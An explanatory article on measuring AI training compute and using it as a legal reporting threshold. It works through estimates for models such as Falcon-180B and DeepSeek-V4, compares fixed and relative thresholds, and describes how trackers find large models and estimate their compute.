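# Monitoring compute-intensive AI development across countries, and national reporting systems

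## What training compute is and why governments want to know about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a developer feeds the model a very large amount of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so training compute is a rough measure of an AI project's size. Governments use it in law to decide which developers must give information to a public authority, and independent researchers use it to work out who is training the largest models, and where.

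A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) cites both measures and introduces a public dataset of such models, which Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, opened in April 2024.

### Operations, and operations per second

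A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

FLOP is a count of the operations performed, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need nearly 400 years to reach 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the training compute of the model in the worked example below.

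Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse, partly because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. The difference matters in law because the American order set a threshold for models in total operations and another for computing clusters in operations per second. A cluster's speed limits what its owner could train in a given time, but it does not show what the owner has trained, or whether the machines are used for training at all. Developers sometimes measure total operations in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

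Sources differ on which stages of development count towards training compute. Developers usually begin with one very long run on general data (pre-training) and then refine the model in shorter stages such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later stages usually used about 1% as much compute, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. A recital of the EU AI Act counts all the stages together. In 2024 the choice made very little difference to the total. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, so it is no longer safe to assume that the later stages add little.

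### Calculating compute from the model

Outsiders can calculate training compute in two ways. One starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the token count includes repeats if the developer uses the same data more than once. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, it works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass involves two calculations, each about as long as the forward pass, so it adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

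Falcon-180B makes a good test case, because its developer published the inputs. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, released the model on 6 September 2023. In its press release, TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), the institute gave a size of 180 billion parameters and a training set of 3.5 trillion tokens. So:

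6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Rahman and colleagues list the same figure for the model. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives the developer's own total as 43,500 petaFLOP/s-days, which converts to 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP.

This agreement almost certainly arises because TII used the same formula as everybody else. The paper also gives totals for two smaller Falcon models, 730 and 2,800 petaFLOP/s-days, and the formula yields 729 and 2,778. The match shows that an outsider with two published numbers could reproduce the developer's own estimate. Confirming that the chips actually performed that many operations would require other evidence.

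The formula is an approximation. For instance, it leaves out part of the work a language model does to compare each token with the tokens before it. Applying Epoch AI's published operation counts for each kind of network layer to Falcon-180B's dimensions (80 layers, texts of 2,048 tokens) puts the omitted work at just under 3% of the total. This share would be larger for models that train on much longer texts.

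A bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. These consist partly of many sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Parameters that a token doesn't use require no operations, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database, prescribes counting only the active ones. If a model has 400 billion parameters but only 40 billion are active for any one token, an observer who knows only the total will overestimate its training compute tenfold.

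### Calculating compute from the hardware

The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs.

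TII trained Falcon-180B on rented machines in Amazon's cloud. In the model card, the technical summary that accompanies a release, TII's *Falcon-180B* lists "up to 4,096 A100 40GB GPUs" and a 16-bit number format, for which 312 teraFLOP/s is the right peak speed. The number of hours is harder to pin down. Neither the model card nor the press release gives it. The figure in circulation, about 7 million chip-hours, appeared in press coverage of the launch, including The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023). If it is right, the chips could at full speed have performed:

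7,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) FLOP/s ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model needed about 3.8 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of 48%.

Utilisation of 48% is high but believable. Epoch AI cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43 to 52% on large language models while trying to maximise it. The result also gives some reason to trust that the press figure is not far too low. If TII had used half as many chip-hours, utilisation would have had to be 96%, which nobody achieves on thousands of chips. If it had used twice as many, utilisation would have been 24%, which is poor but quite possible. The calculation is therefore much better at detecting a claimed number of chip-hours that is too low than one that is too high.

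An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the parameter or token count would have to assume a utilisation rate. For Falcon-180B, assuming 30 to 50% gives 2.4 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly right but imprecise. Such guesses are the norm, since Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of compute. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model when the developer has published enough information.

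The figure of "up to 4,096" chips is a maximum, because the cluster grew while TII was using it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put the cluster at 3,136 chips while a successor to the earlier 40-billion-parameter Falcon, evidently this model, was in training. Seven million chip-hours would occupy 4,096 chips for 71 days, so the run must have lasted longer than that. Someone who knew only the maximum and assumed that all 4,096 chips ran for five months would have estimated nearly 15 million chip-hours, about double the reported figure.

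### Why compute attracts regulators

Heim and Koessler's paper and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) both argue that a government that wants to know about powerful AI models should start by asking about compute. It could instead ask what the models can do, how many people use them, or what data went into them. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so they should not count as two independent opinions, but much of their argument can be checked against the Falcon case.

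Training compute is easy to obtain. For Falcon-180B, two figures from a press release were enough. Testing what a model can do is harder because it requires access to the model, specialists and a decision about which abilities to test. Training runs that use more compute also tend to cost more. Rahman and colleagues estimate that a 10^23 FLOP run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a threshold well above that level excludes students, most universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

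A developer can estimate training compute early, because it has to choose the number of parameters before training starts and normally plans the amount of data too, whereas users and test results exist only once there is a model. TII, for example, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) along a fixed curve to a tenth of its peak, which required knowing roughly where the run would end. An authority can therefore ask about a model before or during training. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of using training compute, since any measure that serves as a first filter has to be available early.

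Large-scale compute is easier to track than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy, because it depends on scarce physical equipment. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production, and Sastry and colleagues point out that a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. The developer is therefore rarely the only party that knows about a large run. AWS provided the compute for Falcon, and its announcement, *Falcon 180B foundation model from TII is now available via Amazon SageMaker*, describes a cluster of approximately 4,000 A100s. AWS bills for this service by the second, so it presumably also has a record of chip-hours more exact than any published figure. The developer was in the United Arab Emirates and the provider was American, so each country's government could have asked an organisation in its own jurisdiction about the run.

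The last property, and the one that gives the others their point, is that compute is correlated with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. The Falcon family fits the pattern:

| Model | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | TII's aggregate score on language tasks |
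|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 730 | 60.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 2,800 | 67.1 |
| Falcon-180B | 43,500 | 70.3 |

The score rises with each increase in compute, but not in proportion. The 40B model used nearly four times the compute of the smallest and scored 6.3 points higher, while a further fifteenfold increase added only 3.2 points. These models also come from a single developer and have broadly similar designs. The link is looser across developers, and Epoch AI says only that performance "remains correlated" with compute when designs and data differ.

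Heim and Koessler argue that the correlation also makes evasion partly self-defeating, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. This holds for a given training method, but less well over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would base the choice of safety measures on evidence about the models themselves.

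### Monitoring and reporting

The public or a government can learn about training compute in two ways, which Sastry and colleagues treat as separate policies. In monitoring, outsiders infer the amount of compute from published evidence, such as papers, press releases, chip counts and the model's performance, without needing anyone's cooperation. In reporting, the law requires a developer, or the compute provider whose machines the developer uses, to tell a public authority.

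Monitoring depends on the evidence that developers make public. TII was unusually open, so the calculation took one line. When Epoch AI's dataset opened in April 2024, it held 81 models with an estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues listed another 86 that might have qualified, but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell. These included Claude 3, then the newest model from the American company Anthropic. They also acknowledged that laboratories may have trained models without announcing them. They had no estimate of how many, and refining the two formulas would not reveal them.

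A reporting duty can cover those models, and training runs that are still only planned, because it does not depend on the developer publishing anything. But it binds only those the law covers, relies on truthful answers, and does not apply to anything below the threshold. Training Falcon-180B, the largest openly documented run of its day, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well under half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about one twenty-sixth of the 10^26 in the American order, so neither threshold would have required TII to report it.

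## Which models count as compute-intensive

Whether a model counts as compute-intensive depends on the threshold used and whether it changes over time. Falcon-180B fell short of both legal thresholds, yet it was trained with 38 times the 10^23 FLOP above which Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale", whatever its year of release. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, so the compute needed to qualify rises as developers train bigger models. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), still defined frontier models as the top ten in June 2026, so anyone quoting a count of them should check which definition produced it.

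### Fixed and relative thresholds

The level of a fixed compute threshold determines who has to take it into account. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. They leave out salaries and experiments, and they assume that Nvidia's H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. The table also includes Rahman and colleagues' rough cost for 10^23 FLOP and Epoch AI's counts from 2025.

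| Threshold | Approximate cost of the compute | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | at least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 33, and possibly another 22 (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | 2 with a numerical estimate (mid-2025) |

The two models in the last row are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI marks the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Its list also includes models with no compute estimate, such as OpenAI's o3, so the true count may have been higher.

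A threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers national projects as well as the biggest companies' models. One example is A.X K1, a South Korean model that its developers present as part of a "Sovereign AI" effort. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A government that used only the 10^25 FLOP threshold would not learn of the model.

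A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers train larger models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only a fiftieth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same training run also gets cheaper over time. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, so a threshold that once applied only to rich companies gradually reaches smaller ones.

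The counts show this drift but overstate it. Epoch AI's dataset of large-scale models grew from 81 models at launch to at least 324 about a year later. Some of that increase must come from older models, which Epoch AI also adds as it finds them.

A top-five rule limits the number of qualifying models because the threshold rises as the field advances, but it would be awkward to write into law. A developer can work out its own compute total, but it needs its rivals' totals to work out its rank, and many of them publish nothing useful. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026. At fivefold growth, a much larger run should have appeared by then. Growth at the top may have slowed, but it seems at least as likely that developers have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to notice larger runs.

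A relative threshold is also flawed in principle, because a model that can help somebody break into a power station remains dangerous after five larger models come out. Rank is useful for studying who leads the field, but a regulator worried about particular abilities also needs a fixed threshold.

### How many models will cross the lines

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the number of models above a given threshold in future years. It first projects the largest training run in each year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it was between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top. Multiplying the share of models above the threshold by the expected number of notable models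 gives the estimate.

Epoch AI's median projection is around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with the 2030 figure falling to 61 if investment stalls and rising to 528 if investment surges and spreads across more developers. Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run and meet its notability criteria, such as heavy use or a record score. For thresholds far below the frontier, it expects the total number of published models to be perhaps four times higher than its count.

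A separate 2025 forecast uses the same notable-models data to estimate how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It is based on releases from 2017 to 2023 and models several scenarios for how later releases will be distributed across levels of training compute. Its 90% interval is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The number of new models above each threshold is also forecast to grow every year. With a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year.

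Epoch AI's 33 models above 10^25 FLOP appeared over about 27 months, from GPT-4 to mid-2025, or roughly 15 a year. At that pace, there would be a little over 80 by the end of 2028, somewhat below the forecast's range. Including the 22 doubtful models raises the projection to about 140. The forecast for 10^25 therefore requires only modest acceleration, or none if the doubtful models count. The forecast for 10^26 is much more speculative, because the number of models would have to grow from two to at least 45 in three and a half years. Counts that end in mid-2025 provide little evidence of whether that is happening.

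### Testing the definition on DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much a threshold can miss. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and slightly less than Falcon-180B's. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, on most benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as V3. V3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters.

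Its successor comes much closer to the line. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the new series, DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of two models:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting pre-training alone, V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold. The table uses the same formula to compare it with other recent open-weight models from China and South Korea. The Kimi K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

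| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K1 | 33 | 10 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

All five models are large-scale by Epoch AI's definition, but by this count none reaches 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's next model, K3, may well do so. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters, so the model would reach that level if trained on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 used.

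### What goes into the total

Whether V4-Pro counts as compute-intensive depends on which compute is counted. There is no agreed standard for this, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and ignore test runs and later refinements, whereas EU law counts compute cumulatively.

In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates takes two operations per active parameter to produce and the usual six to learn from. On that basis, V4-Pro would cross 10^25 FLOP after generating about 760 billion tokens, equal to 2.3% of its pre-training data. If the rule counted only the learning, it would take about a trillion tokens. Using the shares that Heim and Koessler found in 2024, 1% extra compute would leave the model just under the threshold and 14% would take it well over.

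Heim and Koessler would leave out compute used after pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that downstream developers refine the same model so often that measuring compute each time would be a heavy burden. These are fair points, but they also cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would allow for this when choosing the threshold and would test the refined model's abilities directly. Testing only helps if the regulator already knows about the model.

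Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", also makes it harder to decide which compute to count. The student can gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then used them as teachers for the single model it released. The specialists' training counts toward the total if the rule covers everything DeepSeek did to improve the released model, but not if it covers only the operations that adjusted that model. A teacher from another company would be harder still to account for, because the student's developer might not know how much compute went into it.

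The same question arises for synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A generator as large as V4-Pro would need about 10^24 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of what V4-Pro's pre-training required. A recital of the EU AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation in training compute. A rule would still have to specify how to count this compute when a developer discards most of the text or uses it to train several models.

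Definitions differ on when a fine-tuned model counts as a new one. A California bill, SB 1047, would have set the boundary at 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. EU law has its own test for modified models. Epoch AI avoids the issue by counting training runs, so its forecast has no separate entry for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. This is sensible for tracking compute, but it leaves out a release that may matter a great deal to someone tracking abilities.

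Training totals exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. One answer takes very little compared with training, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that answering millions of users can eventually take several orders of magnitude more. The exclusion matters because reasoning models often do better when they write out more intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, which used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, reached comparable results on reasoning tasks when it was allowed more of these steps. It still did worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex tasks that required a long series of actions. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users let them use when answering.

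### The argument for using compute as a trigger

Given all this, why use compute at all? The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More training compute tends to bring more capability.
2. More capability brings more potential for harm.
3. So a model with very high training compute warrants a closer look.

DeepSeek-V3 is an obvious objection to the first premise, and there are newer ones. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the base version of its September 2026 model performs about as well as V4-Pro's. The new model has 8 or 16 billion active parameters, against 49 billion for V4-Pro. Even at 16 billion, it would have needed about 100 trillion tokens to use as much pre-training compute as V4-Pro. DeepSeek credits part of the improvement to better data preparation, which a count of operations doesn't capture. These results come from the company's internal tests and deserve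 some caution, but they are consistent with research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which found that better algorithms improved language models as much as doubling compute every nine months would. If that rate held for three years, a developer could then match an old 10^25 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Defenders of the first premise can reply that better methods spread, and a developer with more compute can use them too. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the leading closed models on reasoning. Epoch AI found that it could estimate compute from benchmark scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, at least for models without extended reasoning. So the premise holds up fairly well for models of the same period, but it is a poor basis for a fixed threshold that is supposed to mean the same thing in 2023 and 2026. Better algorithms are a reason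 to lower a threshold over time, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and recommend regular review, which is reasonable but leaves open whether a legislator should raise or lower the threshold.

Even where more compute reliably improves a model's predictions, particular abilities can improve suddenly. OpenAI's early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. This may not matter much to a regulator, because an attack on a computer system also either works or fails.

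Tests of hacking ability give some support to the second premise, since more capable systems were better at hacking, which is dangerous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of writing attacks that exploit flaws in V8, a widely used software engine. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. In a longer test, K3 finished the whole scenario once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

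But testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove any safeguards it has. The weaker model could therefore be more dangerous in practice. Heim and Koessler note that harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. A compute threshold can also miss narrow models. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in fields including biology and found no biological ones, so a threshold at that level would miss a dangerous biological model unless it used far more compute than any known one.

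Some critics accept that the government should collect information but reject compute as the trigger. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took this position on a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argues that some high-compute models pose little threat while more efficient ones could pose far more. It proposes basing reporting on performance, with thresholds that are updated as AI changes. It also cites draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute, which recommended assessing risk by what models can do.

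Test results are clearly a better guide to what makes a model dangerous than a count of operations, but they arrive only after training, which is a weakness in a trigger for reporting. If a test score triggered legal duties, a developer would have a reason to hold it down, and could do so without making the model much weaker. Someone would also have to choose the tests and replace them as models became too capable for them.

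Heim and Koessler reply that compute serves only as a first filter, and that a closer examination should determine the safeguards. They compare this with American environmental assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then examine the risk in detail. Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties than more precise ones.

I find this reply convincing for only half of the problem.

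It places little burden on the developers of large but harmless models, who lose only the time it takes to file a report. But it misses dangerous models below the line, which never reach the closer examination. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other triggers, such as capability tests to catch the most capable models or user numbers to catch the most widely used. A lower line would also help. At 10^24 FLOP, all five models in the table of open-weight models would have qualified, including DeepSeek-V3. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 counts, the number of models above such a line would have been between the 33 known to exceed 10^25 and the 324 or more above 10^23.

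## How independent trackers find large models and estimate their compute

These counts all depend on someone finding the models and estimating how much compute each one took. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards. Epoch AI describes it as the largest of its kind, and other researchers build on it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), takes its figures on notable models from a copy dated 12 February 2026. If Epoch AI misses a model or misjudges its size, other publications are likely to repeat the mistake.

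### Searching for models

Rahman and colleagues built the original dataset of large-scale models by collecting candidates and then estimating how much compute each had used. They started with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because models with more compute tend to score higher. Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their software, kept a leaderboard for each benchmark. The team examined the top model on every leaderboard with more than 100 entries, and every model on the site with at least a billion parameters. They also searched a Stanford leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, where users chat with two models at once and pick the better answer.

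Many open-weight models never reach the top of a leaderboard, so the team also searched Hugging Face, a repository of such models, for any with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. The size filter was unlikely to exclude models trained with over 10^23 FLOP at the time, because a model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that level, nearly five times as many as Falcon-180B used.

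The team read recent blog posts and press releases from Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, though not exhaustively. Searching the scholarly literature turned up nothing that the other methods had missed. This is not very surprising, because only 17 of the 81 models in the final dataset had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and 28 had no academic-style paper at all.

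These sources favour developers who publish in English. To compensate, Rahman and colleagues searched the web in fifteen other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Japanese and Korean. In each language, they entered three to six AI-related keywords into the most popular search engine and looked at the top 100 results from 2020 onwards.

Searches in Chinese were among the most productive. The team used Google Translate to put terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese, searched for them on Baidu, China's main search engine, and noted every AI model in the first 100 results. They then researched each model to see whether it had reached 10^23 FLOP. The Baidu searches alone found what they call a large number of unfamiliar large-scale models. The team also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank models on Chinese-language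 tests, for models they had missed. An English-only search would have undercounted China's models, so any ranking of countries depends partly on which languages the search covers.

The search produced the April 2024 dataset of 81 models and a separate list of 86 unconfirmed ones. To compile the second list, the team took models published since 2022 whose compute was unknown. They removed fine-tuned versions of other models and anything with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training examples. They then checked the rest by hand and removed those whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller training run. Some of the 86 may still fall below the compute threshold. More than half of the 167 candidates had no usable compute figure, and image, video and robotics models made up a larger share of the unconfirmed list than of the confirmed one.

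The 3-billion-parameter cut-off would be riskier today. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens, the same number as A.X K1, would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The list needs continuous updating. In 2024 the plan was to run an automated news search in five of the fifteen languages each month, covering each language once a quarter. Epoch AI now runs an automated search every week, adds models that its staff find themselves, and says that major models should generally appear within two weeks of release. It names only Google's search service in its description of the weekly search. Because Baidu contributed so much in 2024, it would be worth testing whether a Google search finds Chinese models equally well.

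For its 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI could search more narrowly because few companies own enough chips for such a training run. It reviewed all recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find models from less familiar developers, it looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it placed at or above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). On two Chinese leaderboards, it used a lower cutoff and examined every model that beat those just under 10^25 FLOP. The search produced the 33 listed models and the 22 doubtful ones.

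### Turning evidence into a number

Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for training compute if there is one. Developers of the largest models rarely state one, though Inflection-2's announcement gave 10^25 FLOP. Without a stated figure, Epoch AI estimates compute using one of the two calculations shown for Falcon-180B, based on either the model (as for Llama 3.1-405B) or the hardware. When it has too little information for either, it can infer compute from benchmark scores.

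Hardware estimates usually have a gap somewhere. For an OpenAI image model called ImageGPT, the company disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format, because a large company was likely to use one in 2020, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

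The number format used in training can affect a compute estimate more than the utilisation guess. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers named the chip and the training time but not the format, so the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of four.

Trackers often have even less information about commercial models. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by the price of renting chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on a statement Anthropic made to the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Anthropic told Mollick that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. From this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That was enough to list the model as above 10^25 FLOP, but not to determine whether it was just above that threshold or ten times higher.

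A tracker's judgement can also move a model across the threshold. Inflection, an American start-up, said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25. But Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that the new model outperformed Inflection-2 and so must have used at least as much compute as it did. That inference is weak, because better data or methods could also explain the improvement.

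Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each meant as a 90% interval. "Confident" means correct to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" to within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" to within a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, the label gives a 90% interval of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That probably overstates the uncertainty about compute, because the label reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and data size.

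Of the 33 models on the 2025 list, Epoch AI marks 9 compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

The benchmark method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. To allow for improvements in algorithms, it includes only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then takes the median across all the benchmarks as its estimate.

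Epoch AI checked how well this works with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute, refitted the curves, and compared the new estimate with the known figure. In one version, it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

| Left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
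| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training run. But two of the seven estimates wrongly placed a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

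An example shows what this error means for a model near the line. Suppose the method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and suppose that errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. In a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations. So, working in natural logarithms:

standard deviation = ln 2.2 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.99

distance to the threshold = ln (10 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.22

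0.22 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

The true figure then has about a 41% chance of being above 10^25. Matching the spread to the upper end of Epoch AI's interval instead gives 39%.

The weaker assumption is that errors are equally likely in both directions. Five of the seven test estimates were too high, and the typical estimate across all seven was about 1.4 times the actual value. Correcting for that would lower the 40% to about 25%. Seven results, four from one family of models, are too few to establish the size of the bias, but overestimation makes sense for efficient newer models. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason.

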